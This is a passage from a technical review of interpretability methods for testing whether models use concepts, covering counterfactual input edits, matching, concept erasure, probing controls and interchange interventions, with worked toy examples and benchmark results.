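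To compute an individual effect exactly, we need to know u. Toker and colleagues know it because they generate their own texts. One of their datasets consists of invented interviews with nurses, and a nurse's department comes from the rule

$$D = \text{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon)$$

where G is 1 for men and 0 for women, R is a code from 0 to 3 for race, and ε is random noise. A result of 1 means intensive care and 2 means psychiatry. For an African American man (G = 1, R = 0) with noise of 0.7, the sum is 1.6, so he works in psychiatry. The individual effect of gender then takes four steps:

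1. Keep the background factors of this interview. These are the noise, a template that sets the order of the questions, and a persona with some facts about the nurse's life.
2. Set G to 0.
3. Recompute everything that depends on gender. The sum is now 1.1, so the nurse works in intensive care.
4. Have the language model write the interview again from the new values, and run the explained model on it.

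One of the published examples makes this very change, from a man in psychiatry to a woman in intensive care.

### Fixed and spreading edits

We could also have changed the nurse's gender and left the department alone. The two edits can give different estimates of the effect. Suppose concept A raises the chance of concept B by 0.6, the model uses only B, and B raises the model's output by 0.5. If we change A and hold B fixed, the effect on the output is 0. If we change A and let B change with it, the average effect is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

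The effect of 0.3 is an average, and it may not be the effect on any single input. If A never prevents B, then B changes for 60% of the inputs, whose outputs rise by 0.5, and the other 40% are unaffected.

Both numbers are correct. The first shows that the model doesn't read A, and the second shows that its outputs would have been different, on average, if A had been different. But both are called the causal concept effect. Goyal and colleagues assume that one can change a concept without changing the others, which they note is false when two concepts exclude each other. Abraham and colleagues also asked for edits that hold the other concepts fixed, while Toker and colleagues let the change affect other concepts. Two papers could therefore report different causal concept effects for the same concept and model, and both be correct.

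### Generated images

The most reliable edits come from generators that the researcher controls completely. Besides drawing bars, Goyal and colleagues pasted a cut-out object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place. They could then measure the object's effect exactly by comparing each photograph with and without it. Even this edit does more than add an object, because the cut-out covers part of the room.

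For images that can't be redrawn, they trained a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network rebuilds the image from that code. Their version also receives labels for the class and the concept. They used it in two ways. The decoder-only method picks a random code, generates one image with the concept and one without, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two. The encoder-decoder method starts from a real image, generates a version with the concept label flipped, and compares the classifier's output for that version with its output for the original.

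They tested both methods where they knew the true effect:

| Images, and how often the concept appears in each class | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder-decoder | Simple difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
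| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The network trained with 99% of horizontal bars red used colour, unlike the one trained with 90%. The decoder-only method's estimates were close to the true effect throughout. The encoder-decoder method, the only one of the two that works for a particular image, often found half the effect or less. This may be because the code for a red bar still contains some information about its colour, so flipping the label doesn't fully recolour the bar. The method also compares a real image with a generated one, so the effect of any blur in the generated image is counted as part of the concept's effect.

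An autoencoder can also learn the correlations it is supposed to remove. If bicycles and cars usually appear together in its training data, it may add a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. The first treats the class itself as the concept, which should have a large effect, and on coloured digits the measured effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2 or so. The second uses a meaningless label assigned by coin toss, which should have no effect, and the measured effect was 0.003. They warn that passing these checks doesn't prove an estimate right. An autoencoder that draws cars with its bicycles could pass both, because the class would still have a large effect and the coin toss isn't correlated with anything.

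### Reviews rewritten by people

Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 reviews from the booking website OpenTable, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Each edit changed one aspect of a review (food, service, ambiance or noise) so that it was described positively, described negatively or not mentioned. For example, a worker might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" and keep the rude waiter. Five other people then labelled each aspect of the text, and five rated the whole review from one to five stars.

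In 99% of cases, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the goal of the edit. But an edit can reach its goal and also change other things. One pair of edited reviews differs only in whether the diners "hated" or "loved" their afternoon. The dataset labels this as a change in ambiance from negative to not mentioned, and the rating goes from one star to five. In another case, a worker who had to make the noise negative replaced the review's only mention of the place being a hotel restaurant with a remark that it was extremely loud, and the rating fell from three stars to one. Such extra changes usually affect the rating less. For 176 edits, two workers had the same review and the same goal, and most of their versions received ratings within one star of each other.

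Abraham and colleagues then trained several models to predict the star rating. For BERT, changing the description of the food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star increase in people's ratings. BERT seems to have reacted too strongly to service (1.42 stars, compared with 0.98 for people) and ambiance (1.27, compared with 0.93).

The dataset's main purpose was to test which explanation methods could predict these effects without seeing the edited reviews. The table gives the methods' average errors for BERT, where lower is better. Each effect is a list of changes in the probabilities of the five ratings. The first column measures the error in the estimate's direction (cosine distance), the second the error in its size, and the third its overall distance from the true effect (Euclidean distance).

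| Method | What it does | Direction | Size | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Finds a real review with the desired aspects | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple model that predicts BERT's output from the four aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | Erases the aspect from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Difference in averages | Compares all reviews with each value | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
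| CausaLM | Retrains the language model to hide the aspect | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | Measures sensitivity along a concept direction | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit among concept directions | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guess | | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Abraham and colleagues included matching only as a baseline but conclude that it did best. It clearly did best on size, but INLP was about level with it on direction, and S-Learner was better overall. The comparison was also uneven, because matching and S-Learner had information about which way the aspect would change that several other methods lacked. TCAV's estimate is much the same whether the food gets better or worse, so it had little chance of getting the direction right.

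### What matching assumes

Matching replaces the edited input with a real one that already has the desired concept value. To estimate the effect of changing C from c to c′ on the output for x, we look for the k most similar inputs with C = c′ and compute

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f(x_j) - f(x)$$

Matching doesn't require anyone to write or draw new inputs, and every input is natural. But the matched review describes a different evening, and its author may have eaten something else and may be more generous. Averaging over several matches reduces such differences if they are random, but otherwise the estimate is biased however many matches we use.

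Matching therefore needs much the same conditions as Raskutti and colleagues set for randomised data, but they must hold among similar inputs. Similar inputs with and without the concept must not differ systematically in anything else that affects the output (ignorability). Every input needs a comparable one with the other concept value (overlap). An input that already has the value c′ must give the same output as it would if the concept were set to c′ (consistency).

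We also have to decide what counts as similar. In the example where A raises the chance of B, matching inputs on B gives an effect of 0, as a fixed edit does. To get 0.3, we have to leave B free and match on the common causes of A and B, so matching on more concepts is not always better.

### LIBERTy

Human edits are an imperfect standard, since nobody knows exactly what the diner would have written after a better meal. Toker and colleagues therefore built three datasets from explicit causal models, so that the right counterfactual follows from the model. One dataset contains the nurse interviews, used to predict violence at work. Another contains patients' posts about their symptoms, used to predict a disease, and the third contains job applicants' personal statements, used to rate the candidates. Each causal model has at least eight concepts, and each dataset has between 932 and 1,317 pairs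 of a text and its counterfactual.

GPT-4o wrote the texts, always choosing its most likely next word. Random choices could have produced two different stories even if only one concept had changed. To keep the texts from all sounding alike, Toker and colleagues gave GPT-4o the personas and templates, many of which came from real posts and statements.

The texts sometimes change less than the concepts do. Thirteen annotators could find 94.2% of the concept values in the texts overall, but only 84.7% in the personal statements. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters out socially sensitive details when it writes. If a candidate's race changes in the causal model but neither version of the text mentions it, a model reading the text can't respond to that change.

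The five explained models were DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5, which they trained on the generated texts, and Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which they only prompted. Let Δ be the true individual effect, with one entry for each possible answer, and let M be an explanation's estimate of it. The error distance is

$$\text{ED} = \text{dist}(\Delta, M)$$

where dist is the mean of the three distances from *CEBaB*. Some methods give scores on a scale of their own, which makes this comparison unfair to them. The second measure, order-faithfulness, only asks whether an explanation ranks two concept changes correctly. With K possible answers, it is the share for which the signs agree:

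$$\text{OF} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\Big[\text{sign}\big(\Delta^{(1)}_k-\Delta^{(2)}_k\big)=\text{sign}\big(M^{(1)}_k-M^{(2)}_k\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a degree raises the probability of "outstanding" by 0.4 and a certificate raises it by 0.1. An explanation that scores them 7 and 1 gets the order of their effects right but not the sizes.

Averaged over inputs, datasets and models, the results were:

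| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on representations fine-tuned for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities of the concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching on representations before fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
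| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Linear erasure with LEACE (disease data and three models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method matched texts with similar activations in a DeBERTa network fine-tuned to predict the correct answer. Toker and colleagues think that training for the task produces more meaningful neighbours. But it also puts texts with similar answers close together, so the nearest text with a different concept value should tend to get a similar output, and the method should underestimate the effect. The scores suggest that this was not a serious problem, or that better matches made up for it.

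The lead was largest when the explained model most resembled the one used for matching. When the explained model was DeBERTa, the error distance was 0.16 and the order-faithfulness was 0.88. When it was GPT-4o, they were 0.48 and 0.70, only slightly better than the scores from matching on concepts. For Llama on the nurse interviews, the network did slightly better before fine-tuning than after.

Rewriting did badly on LIBERTy, although Toker and colleagues note that it had beaten matching on *CEBaB*. They attribute the difference to the texts each benchmark uses for comparison. *CEBaB* uses edits by crowdworkers, who make small changes to an existing text. Language models edit in a similar way, so they can score well on it. The LIBERTy texts follow invented causal rules that a language model has no access to.

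Another part of the explanation may be that a small edit tends to leave the other concepts alone, while LIBERTy's counterfactuals let the change spread. The language model would then have estimated a different effect, not the same effect badly. That can't account for everything, because matching on concept values also holds the other concepts fixed and still did better. Telling the language model more helped somewhat. On the personal statements, order-faithfulness rose from 0.49 when the prompt named only the concept to change to 0.58 when it listed all the concepts and warned that some might need adjusting. (Toker and colleagues call a different prompt the best, but it scored 0.54.)

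### How sensitive was GPT-4o to race, gender and age?

Toker and colleagues also used the counterfactuals to measure how much each model responds to each concept. They added up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible answers, which gives at most 2. For comparison, they calculated the effect that the causal model gives each concept on the correct answer:

| Dataset and concept | GPT-4o's response | Effect built into the data |
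|---|---|---|
| Statements: race | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| Statements: gender | 0.208 | 0.369 |
| Statements: age | 0.355 | 0.913 |
| Statements: education | 0.679 | 1.357 |
| Statements: certificates | 0.227 | 0.599 |
| Interviews: race | 0.724 | 0.484 |
| Interviews: gender | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| Interviews: age | 0.300 | 1.154 |
| Interviews: department | 1.203 | 1.232 |

These figures only partly support their view that alignment training made GPT-4o insensitive to demographic concepts. Its response to most of these concepts was weaker than the built-in effect, but its response to race in the interviews was stronger than the built-in effect and the strongest of all five models. On the personal statements, it also responded weakly to education and certificates, which alignment training is unlikely to have targeted. GPT-4o had no access to the training data, so there was no reason to expect it to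 reproduce the invented effects. For the personal statements, it was even instructed to take demographic details into account.

GPT-4o's apparent response to race in the interviews may be a response to the department. In the causal model, race and gender influence which department a nurse works in, but age doesn't. GPT-4o responded strongly to the department, fairly strongly to race and gender, and weakly to age. Spreading edits, which let the department change along with race or gender, would produce this pattern even if GPT-4o responded only to the department. A fixed edit, which changes race and keeps the nurse in the same department, could show whether GPT-4o responds to race itself.

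### Matching inside an aircraft controller

In a November 2026 study, Rountree and colleagues apply matching to a model's concept values. One simulated aircraft follows another through a series of manoeuvres, and a network computes the follower's pitch and roll from four concepts. The follower aims either ahead of the leader ("lead pursuit") or behind it ("lag pursuit"), and it either climbs or dives, so two concepts are always active and two inactive. An explanation that lists only the active concepts is misleading if the values of the inactive concepts also affect the follower's pitch and roll.

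To compare climbing with diving during lead pursuit, the procedure is:

1. Take a test situation and find similar ones in which the aircraft is climbing, and others in which it is diving. All of them involve lead pursuit.
2. Run the network on these matches and record the values in the four concept slots.
3. Build mixed sets of values, with some slots from a climbing match and the rest from a diving match. The climb and dive slots always come from the same match, so that no set contains both or neither.
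4. Feed these sets to the last part of the network, and measure how far the output moves when one slot switches from its climbing value to its diving value. Average over many matches and over every order of switching the slots.

If IEⱼ is the average movement due to slot j, the inactive concepts' share of the effect is

$$\rho_{\text{inactive}} = \frac{\sum_{j\ \text{inactive}}\lVert \text{IE}_j\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \text{IE}_k\rVert}$$

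The procedure doesn't edit any input. Ignorability is easier to justify here than for restaurant reviews because the output depends only on the slots, so no hidden factor can influence both the slots and the output. Overlap is still a problem because some situations have no close match. For those, the method uses the nearest situation it can find.

Rountree and colleagues compared their network, CCW-Net, with an earlier design, CW-Net. CCW-Net shrinks the values of absent concepts towards zero, and its training penalises inactive concepts that affect the output. Inactive concepts accounted for 5.5% of the effect on the output in CCW-Net, 11.9% when it was trained without the causal terms, and 50.0% in CW-Net, which is the share expected if the effect were spread evenly over the four slots. CW-Net still identified the type of pursuit correctly 91.2% of the time, and climbing or diving 98.2%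 of the time. In a separate test of CCW-Net, mislabelling 10% of the concepts in the training data raised the inactive concepts' share from 2.7% to 28.4% but hardly changed concept accuracy.

These percentages count a slot's effect only when its own label stays the same. For example, the lead-pursuit slot's effect is how far the output moves when the aircraft goes from climbing to diving. The climb and dive slots may have a much larger effect in that comparison, but it isn't included in the total. So 50% could be half of a large effect or half of a very small one. If a network's slots responded only to their own concepts, all the counted effects would be close to zero, and small mismatches between the situations could determine the shares.

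A second task, in which a network drives a car round a track, gives stronger evidence. Only one of its three concepts (straight, left and right) is active at a time, so the active concept's share does include the effect of its own change. In CW-Net, that share was only 33.1%. For instance, when the car went from driving straight to turning left, the "right" slot moved the output about as far as the two slots whose labels had changed. In CCW-Net, the active concept's share was 89.8%, and training without the causal terms lowered it only to 87.5%.

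## Why do the tests disagree, and which suits which claim?

We can run most of the tests from the earlier sections on one small model, where we know what the output depends on. Let A and B be two concepts that are each present in half of the inputs, and are either both present or both absent in 90% of them. The representation stores both as h = (A, B), with 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". The output score is s = B, so the output doesn't depend on A. The model answers "yes" when the score is above 0.5.

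A still carries information about the answer, because it usually agrees with B. When A is present, 90% of the answers are "yes", and when it is absent, 10% are. These proportions match those for the coloured bars, so the mutual information is again 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A adds 0 bits once we know B. A linear probe with weights (1, 0) reads A without error, but overwriting the stored A, for example by changing h from (1, 1) to (0, 1), does not change the score.

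### Erasing a concept the model doesn't use

LEACE makes the average activations the same with and without a concept, so here it has to change B as well as A. B averages 0.9 when A is present and 0.1 when A is absent, and a linear probe could use that gap of 0.8 to predict A. LEACE therefore sets the stored A to a constant 0.5 and subtracts from B the part that A predicts:

$$B' = B - 0.8\,(A-0.5)$$

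The 0.8 is also the slope of the best line for predicting B from A. Both concepts are present in 45% of inputs, compared with 25% if they were independent, so their covariance is 0.20. Dividing by the variance of A, which is 0.25, gives 0.8. The scores change as follows:

| A | B | Share of inputs | Score before | Score after | Answer before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 1 | 0.6 | Yes |
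| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0 | −0.4 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 0 | 0.4 | No |

Erasing A moves every score by 0.4 but changes no answers. If the threshold were 0.7, the intact model would give the same answers, but erasing A would change 45% of all answers from "yes" to "no". So the apparent importance of A depends on whether we measure scores or answers, and on a choice of threshold that doesn't affect the intact model's answers.

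If we now restore A, as amnesic probing does to check for collateral damage, the model can recover completely, because B′ + 0.8(A − 0.5) = B. The erasure damaged B, and A is exactly what is needed to repair it, so a researcher who saw the scores change and then recover might wrongly conclude that the model relies on A.

INLP does more harm. Removing its first probe's direction, (1, 0), changes no scores. But a new probe can still predict A from B with 90% accuracy, so INLP also removes (0, 1). The score is then always 0, which changes half of the answers. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, removing two random directions would do almost nothing, so the usual random control would not reveal the mistake.

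The result of editing the input depends on what we hold fixed. If we change A and keep B fixed, the output doesn't change. If A causes B in the world and we let B respond, B is present 90% of the time after we add A and 10% of the time after we remove it, so the average effect on the score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If B causes A, or the two share a cause, changing A doesn't change B and the effect is 0.

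| Test of A | Result | Does it suggest that the model uses A? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the output | 0.53 bits | Yes |
| Mutual information given B | 0 bits | No |
| Probe accuracy | 100% | Yes, if we take decodable to mean used |
| Overwriting the stored A | No change | No |
| LEACE, measured by scores | All move by 0.4 | Yes |
| LEACE, measured by answers | No change | No |
| INLP | Half the answers change | Yes |
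| Editing the input with B fixed | No change | No |
| Editing the input and letting B follow | 0.8 if A causes B, otherwise 0 | Depends on the world |

All these numbers are correct, and some matter for claims other than whether the model uses A. Suppose A is a protected attribute such as gender, and B is a gap in someone's employment history. The 0.53 bits mean that the model violates demographic parity. Raskutti and colleagues describe another rule, counterfactual fairness, which requires the distribution of predictions to stay the same when we set the protected attribute to a different value. The model violates this rule if gender causes employment gaps and satisfies it otherwise. A company could correctly show that its model ignores gender when employment history stays the same, but that would not show that the model satisfies either rule.

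### The same disagreement in larger networks

Some published disagreements have similar explanations. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small networks to track a changing state, such as whether the number of 1s in a string so far is odd or even. On this task and one involving permutations, removing the direction of a probe for the state reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. But the same information was available in other directions, so a new probe trained on the edited activations was about as accurate as the old one. The small drop in the models' accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it would usually be that they don't need this information.

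Jiang then used INLP to remove many more directions. In nine of the ten combinations of task and network type, this eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance, while removing equally many random directions eliminated at most 3.9%. The single-direction test had clearly been misleading. The INLP result is also more reliable here than in the two-concept model, because the state that Jiang erased was itself the correct answer to the task. If it had been a concept that merely accompanies the answer, INLP could have reduced accuracy just as much in a model that did not use it.

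One of Jiang's networks shows the opposite risk. After INLP had removed 23 directions, a new linear probe did no better than chance, but the network still solved the odd-or-even task as well as before. It may have used a nonlinear trace of the state. LEACE also leaves a nonlinear trace in the two-concept model. The four values of B′ are all different, so a nonlinear probe could still read A from them perfectly.

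The tests also disagree in medical language models. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that erasing a decodable direction with LEACE lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, but steering with a fixed vector didn't correct the models' errors. The paper treats the loss as evidence against a purely correlational account because it was specific to that direction. But in the two-concept model, LEACE also causes damage specific to one direction, even though the model never uses the erased concept. The loss and the failure of steering are therefore compatible with a direction that only correlates with something the models use, or with one that matters but has to be steered differently for each input.

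The best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one to remove. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports that the direction that best distinguished the concept was the least effective to ablate of those tested. Jiang also found that probes were most accurate in later layers than those where removing the probe's direction did the most harm. In the language model Pythia-160M, a probe for bracket nesting depth was most accurate in layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage in layer 7.

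### Effects that cancel

As in the XOR network, an average effect of zero can hide large effects on every input, and this can happen even when the two concepts are correlated. Suppose another model has the same representation, but its score is 0.75 when A and B agree and 0.25 when they differ. We now change A from absent to present and hold B fixed:

- If B is present, the score rises from 0.25 to 0.75, an effect of +0.5.
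- If B is absent, the score falls from 0.75 to 0.25, an effect of −0.5.

B is present half the time, so the average effect is zero. The mutual information between A and the score is also zero, because A and B agree 90% of the time whether or not A is present. But A affects the score on every input. The average absolute effect is 0.5, and once B is known, A adds 0.47 bits of information about the score.

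Attribution scores can hide effects in the same way. A causal Shapley value measures how much setting one feature changes the expected prediction, averaged over all the sets of other features that one could set first. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a feature with no effect always gets a value of zero, but a feature with an effect can also get zero, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel. They say they know of no work showing how often this happens in practice.

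The simplest remedy is to report signed effects for individual inputs, as Tiwari and colleagues did for their truth features. Splitting the results by any concept that might reverse the effect, as B does here, also helps.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) checked for cancellation in a steering experiment on a truth direction. Pushing every input the same way had no consistent effect, so the experiment also included a version in which the sign of the push depended on the true answer. The two versions gave identical results, but a difference was unlikely because both applied the same push for one of the two true answers, and for the other the model never answered truthfully in any condition. A check for cancellation is informative only if the output can move in both directions.

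### What each test can get wrong

In the next table, a false positive is a result that suggests a model uses a concept when it doesn't, and a false negative is the reverse.

| Test | Question it answers | What it holds fixed | Main false positive | Main false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the output | Does the concept predict the output? | Nothing | The concept accompanies another that the model uses | Effects cancel, or the concept is rare |
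| Mutual information given other concepts | Does the concept add to what the others predict? | The other concepts, at values that occur in the data | The list omits a correlated concept that the model uses | Another concept is nearly a copy |
| Probe | Can one read the concept from the activations? | The whole network | Later layers never use the information | The concept has a form that the probe can't read |
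| Erasure | Does the output change when linear probes fail? | The input and earlier layers | The edit damages correlated concepts | Nonlinear traces remain, or later layers rebuild the concept |
| Ablating a direction or feature | Does the output change without this piece? | The input, earlier layers and the rest of the layer | The edit pushes activations outside their usual range | Other pieces carry the same information |
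| Patching | Does a value from another input change the output? | Everything else at that layer | The copied value also contains other concepts | Other components compensate |
| Steering | Can a push in this direction change the output? | The input and the other directions at that layer | The push is too strong to resemble normal activity | The push is too weak or in the wrong place |
| Correcting a bottleneck concept | Does the true value improve the answer? | The other concept values | The old value held leaked information | The old value was already right |
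| Input edit with other concepts fixed | Does the model respond to the concept itself? | The other concepts | The edit changes something else too | Effects cancel, or the edit barely shows |
| Input edit that spreads | Would the output differ if the concept had been different? | The background causes | The model responds only to a consequence of the concept | Effects along different routes cancel |

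The false positive in the last row is an error only if the claim is that the model uses the concept itself. An effect of gender through employment history still supports the claim that applicants would have received different scores had they been of another gender.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also warns against treating steering, erasure and distributed alignment search as interchangeable. Successful steering shows that a direction contributes to the output, but not how many dimensions the model uses to produce it. The paper treats erasure as a test of whether a direction is necessary, and uses distributed alignment search to estimate the number of dimensions (at most five in the models it studied). The two-concept model qualifies the claim about erasure, because damage shows only that the edit removed something the model needed, which may be a different concept.

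### Comparison with random networks

High probe accuracy doesn't show that training taught the network to represent the concept, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparing the trained network with copies whose weights are random. The title refers to a study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. The researchers' standard analyses showed regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because they had deliberately not corrected for testing thousands of regions at once.

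The test works with any method that produces a score. Let T be the score for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy. Apply the same method to N random networks and count how many of them score at least T. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least } T}{N+1}$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe:

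- For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT, although the advantage grew in later layers.
- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers remained significantly better than random networks, and the size of the advantage shrank a good deal.
- For the location of places, the paper used the language model Pythia-160M and randomised everything except the embeddings, which turn words into vectors. A probe on the embeddings alone already reached an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, though by the last layers the difference was highly significant.

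Probes do well on random networks because these networks preserve much of their input. If a review contains "wonderful", the activations in a random network probably still reflect this, and a probe can learn to use it. The paper cautions that a non-significant result doesn't mean a layer lacks the information. Nor does it mean that the network doesn't use it. BERT could depend heavily on part-of-speech information that its embeddings already contain, and the test would not detect this because training the later layers did not make the information easier to read. The random-network test is therefore a good control for the claim that a network has learned to compute a concept, but it doesn't test whether the network uses the concept.

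Interventions need this control too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies interchange interventions in which a trained function translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. Researchers swap one of these variables between two inputs, translate back, and check whether the network now gives the answer the algorithm would give. With flexible nonlinear translations, language models with random weights passed this check 100% of the time on a task that asks for the name of the person who receives something. The random models couldn't do the task, so the translation must have produced the matching answers.

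### Several explanations can fit the same interventions

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them is unrestricted. Passing an interchange test is therefore informative only if we also restrict how the network may store variables. Most studies avoid the problem by allowing only linear translations, but this assumes that the network stores variables linearly, which the test itself doesn't check. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the translation should be.

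Several explanations can also fit the results because nobody has tried the intervention that would separate them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two internal units both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If researchers test an explanation by setting every unit outside it to 0, either unit alone reproduces the output, and so do both together. Choosing the smallest explanation doesn't identify a single answer, because the two units behave identically.

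We can separate the three explanations by intervening on each unit. If we set the first unit to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The explanation with only the second unit predicts 0, so we can discard it. The same intervention on the second unit rules out the explanation with only the first, which leaves the one with both. Adding interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit exactly, but in a large network we rarely know in advance which ones to add.

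*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure. Each image contains three handwritten digits. The first digit selects the left one of the other two if it is below 5, and the right one otherwise. The correct answer is whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the training images, high digits are reddish and low ones greenish. Networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind, but when the researchers edited one digit, 26% of the answers disagreed with the digits' shapes because the networks had learned to go by colour.

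For a second set of networks, the procedure tests what each one responds to. It starts with all the candidate explanations that fit the network's ordinary behaviour and picks an edit for which at least two of them predict different results. It tries the edit on the network and discards the explanations that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until the remaining explanations make the same predictions, within a small tolerance, for every allowed edit up to a chosen size. This took an average of 13.6 edits per image. If the true explanation was among the original candidates, the remaining explanations must also be right about all those edits, and they were in all 1,728 such runs. Their predictions may still differ for larger edits.

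The guarantee fails if the true explanation was never a candidate. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks, each with a unit that appeared to hold the value of the first digit but had no effect on the choice between left and right, which the network made by another route. Every candidate explanation predicted that changing this unit would change the output, so testing that prediction would not have helped the procedure choose between them. With the largest edits allowed, 97% of the runs that included edits to the unit ended with a false guarantee. Trying 20 additional edits at random exposed 69% of these false guarantees. Researchers who compare explanations should therefore also test some predictions that all their explanations share.

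The spreading edit in the two-concept model leaves a different uncertainty, about which individuals a change in A would affect. One possible rule is that B always matches A in 90% of cases and always takes the opposite value in the other 10%. Changing A then changes the score by +1 for 90% of inputs and −1 for 10%. Another is that B copies A in 80% of cases and a coin toss decides the rest, so the effect is +1 for 80% and 0 for 20%. Under either rule, A and B agree 90% of the time and the average effect is 0.8. Rerunning the model can't show which rule holds, because the rules differ in how A produces B in the world.

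### What the evidence licenses

In Joshi and colleagues' refusal example, a probe shows that refusal is decodable from a layer. Replacing the layer's activations can show an effect under the tested conditions, and a successful edit to one run shows an effect in that run. Decodability is enough for a claim about predicting refusals if the probe also works on new prompts.

None of this shows that the model needs the layer to refuse. Patching some components may be enough to produce a refusal even if others could also have produced it. To test for necessity, we ablate the components on prompts the model refuses and see whether it complies. Joshi and colleagues class necessity as a counterfactual claim, which requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed. Rerunning a frozen network is easy, but it is harder to choose what should replace the ablated activations and to decide whether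 components that compensate for the loss count against necessity. Calling the components *the* refusal mechanism is a further claim that also requires ruling out alternatives.

A steering vector that reliably produces refusals gives its user some control over them. Joshi and colleagues don't accept this as evidence that the model itself has a refusal variable, because the vector may combine several concepts or exploit a shortcut. They would check whether the vector also works on other kinds of prompts, affects little besides refusal, and combines predictably with other interventions.

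Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half can be read as stronger than the methods support. The result depends on how one reads common verbs. They say "encodes", for example, can imply a counterfactual claim, though many researchers use it to mean only that a probe succeeds. They therefore blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings.

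Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask researchers to list the assumptions that connect their measurements to their causal claims. None of the ten papers they read had a section for this. They report the same result for a set of 30 papers, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found such a section.

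### An order of tests

For a claim that a model's output depends on a concept, it makes sense to start with the input, because editing an input doesn't require finding the concept inside the network. A reasonable order is:

1. State which output and which inputs the claim covers, whether other concepts stay fixed or follow the change, and whether the claim is about an average or about single inputs.
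2. Edit the concept in many inputs and record every change in the output with its sign. Include inputs where the concept occurs without its usual companions. If good edits are impossible, match similar inputs instead.
3. If the claim also says where the network holds the concept, use probes to find candidate places. Patch the whole activation vector there before patching any single direction.
4. If the claim is that the network needs the information in that place, erase it and measure the loss.
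5. Repeat the decisive test on new inputs, with the layer, direction and strength already chosen.

For the two-concept model, step 2 would settle whether the model uses A, because the score doesn't change with A when B stays fixed. Erasing anything would then be unnecessary. The order is different for other claims. Someone who only wants to control a model can start with steering, and someone who suspects that effects depend on combinations of concepts shouldn't use mutual information to decide which concepts to test.

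The controls depend on the test:

- **Probes:** report the same probe's accuracy on random networks and with shuffled labels.
- **Erasure and ablation:** train new probes on the edited activations, including nonlinear ones. Compare the damage with that from random edits that remove as many dimensions and move the activations as far. Also measure what happened to correlated concepts. In the two-concept model, this would reveal that LEACE had changed the stored B.
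- **Patching:** copy activations from inputs that should make no difference as well as from ones that should. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) did this with written reasoning that mentioned several candidate answers. Copying in the activations from just before another candidate made the model mention that candidate next in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% for activations from a random position. Activations from another mention of the same candidate left the next mention unchanged 98.2% of the time.
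- **Results of zero:** show that the procedure can detect an effect where there is one. The same paper also tried steering, but a planned check on the steering procedure failed, so the paper drew no conclusion from the result.
- **Choice of layer:** say how the choice was made when several layers tie. In one of Jiang's networks, probes were perfect at two layers, but removing the probe's direction cost 12% to 14% of accuracy at one and nothing at the other.

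Lin and Liu would also state how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails. For the spreading edit in the two-concept model, the statement would be that the effect of A is 0.8 if A causes B and 0 if it doesn't.

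## Can models be built so that dependence and influence agree?

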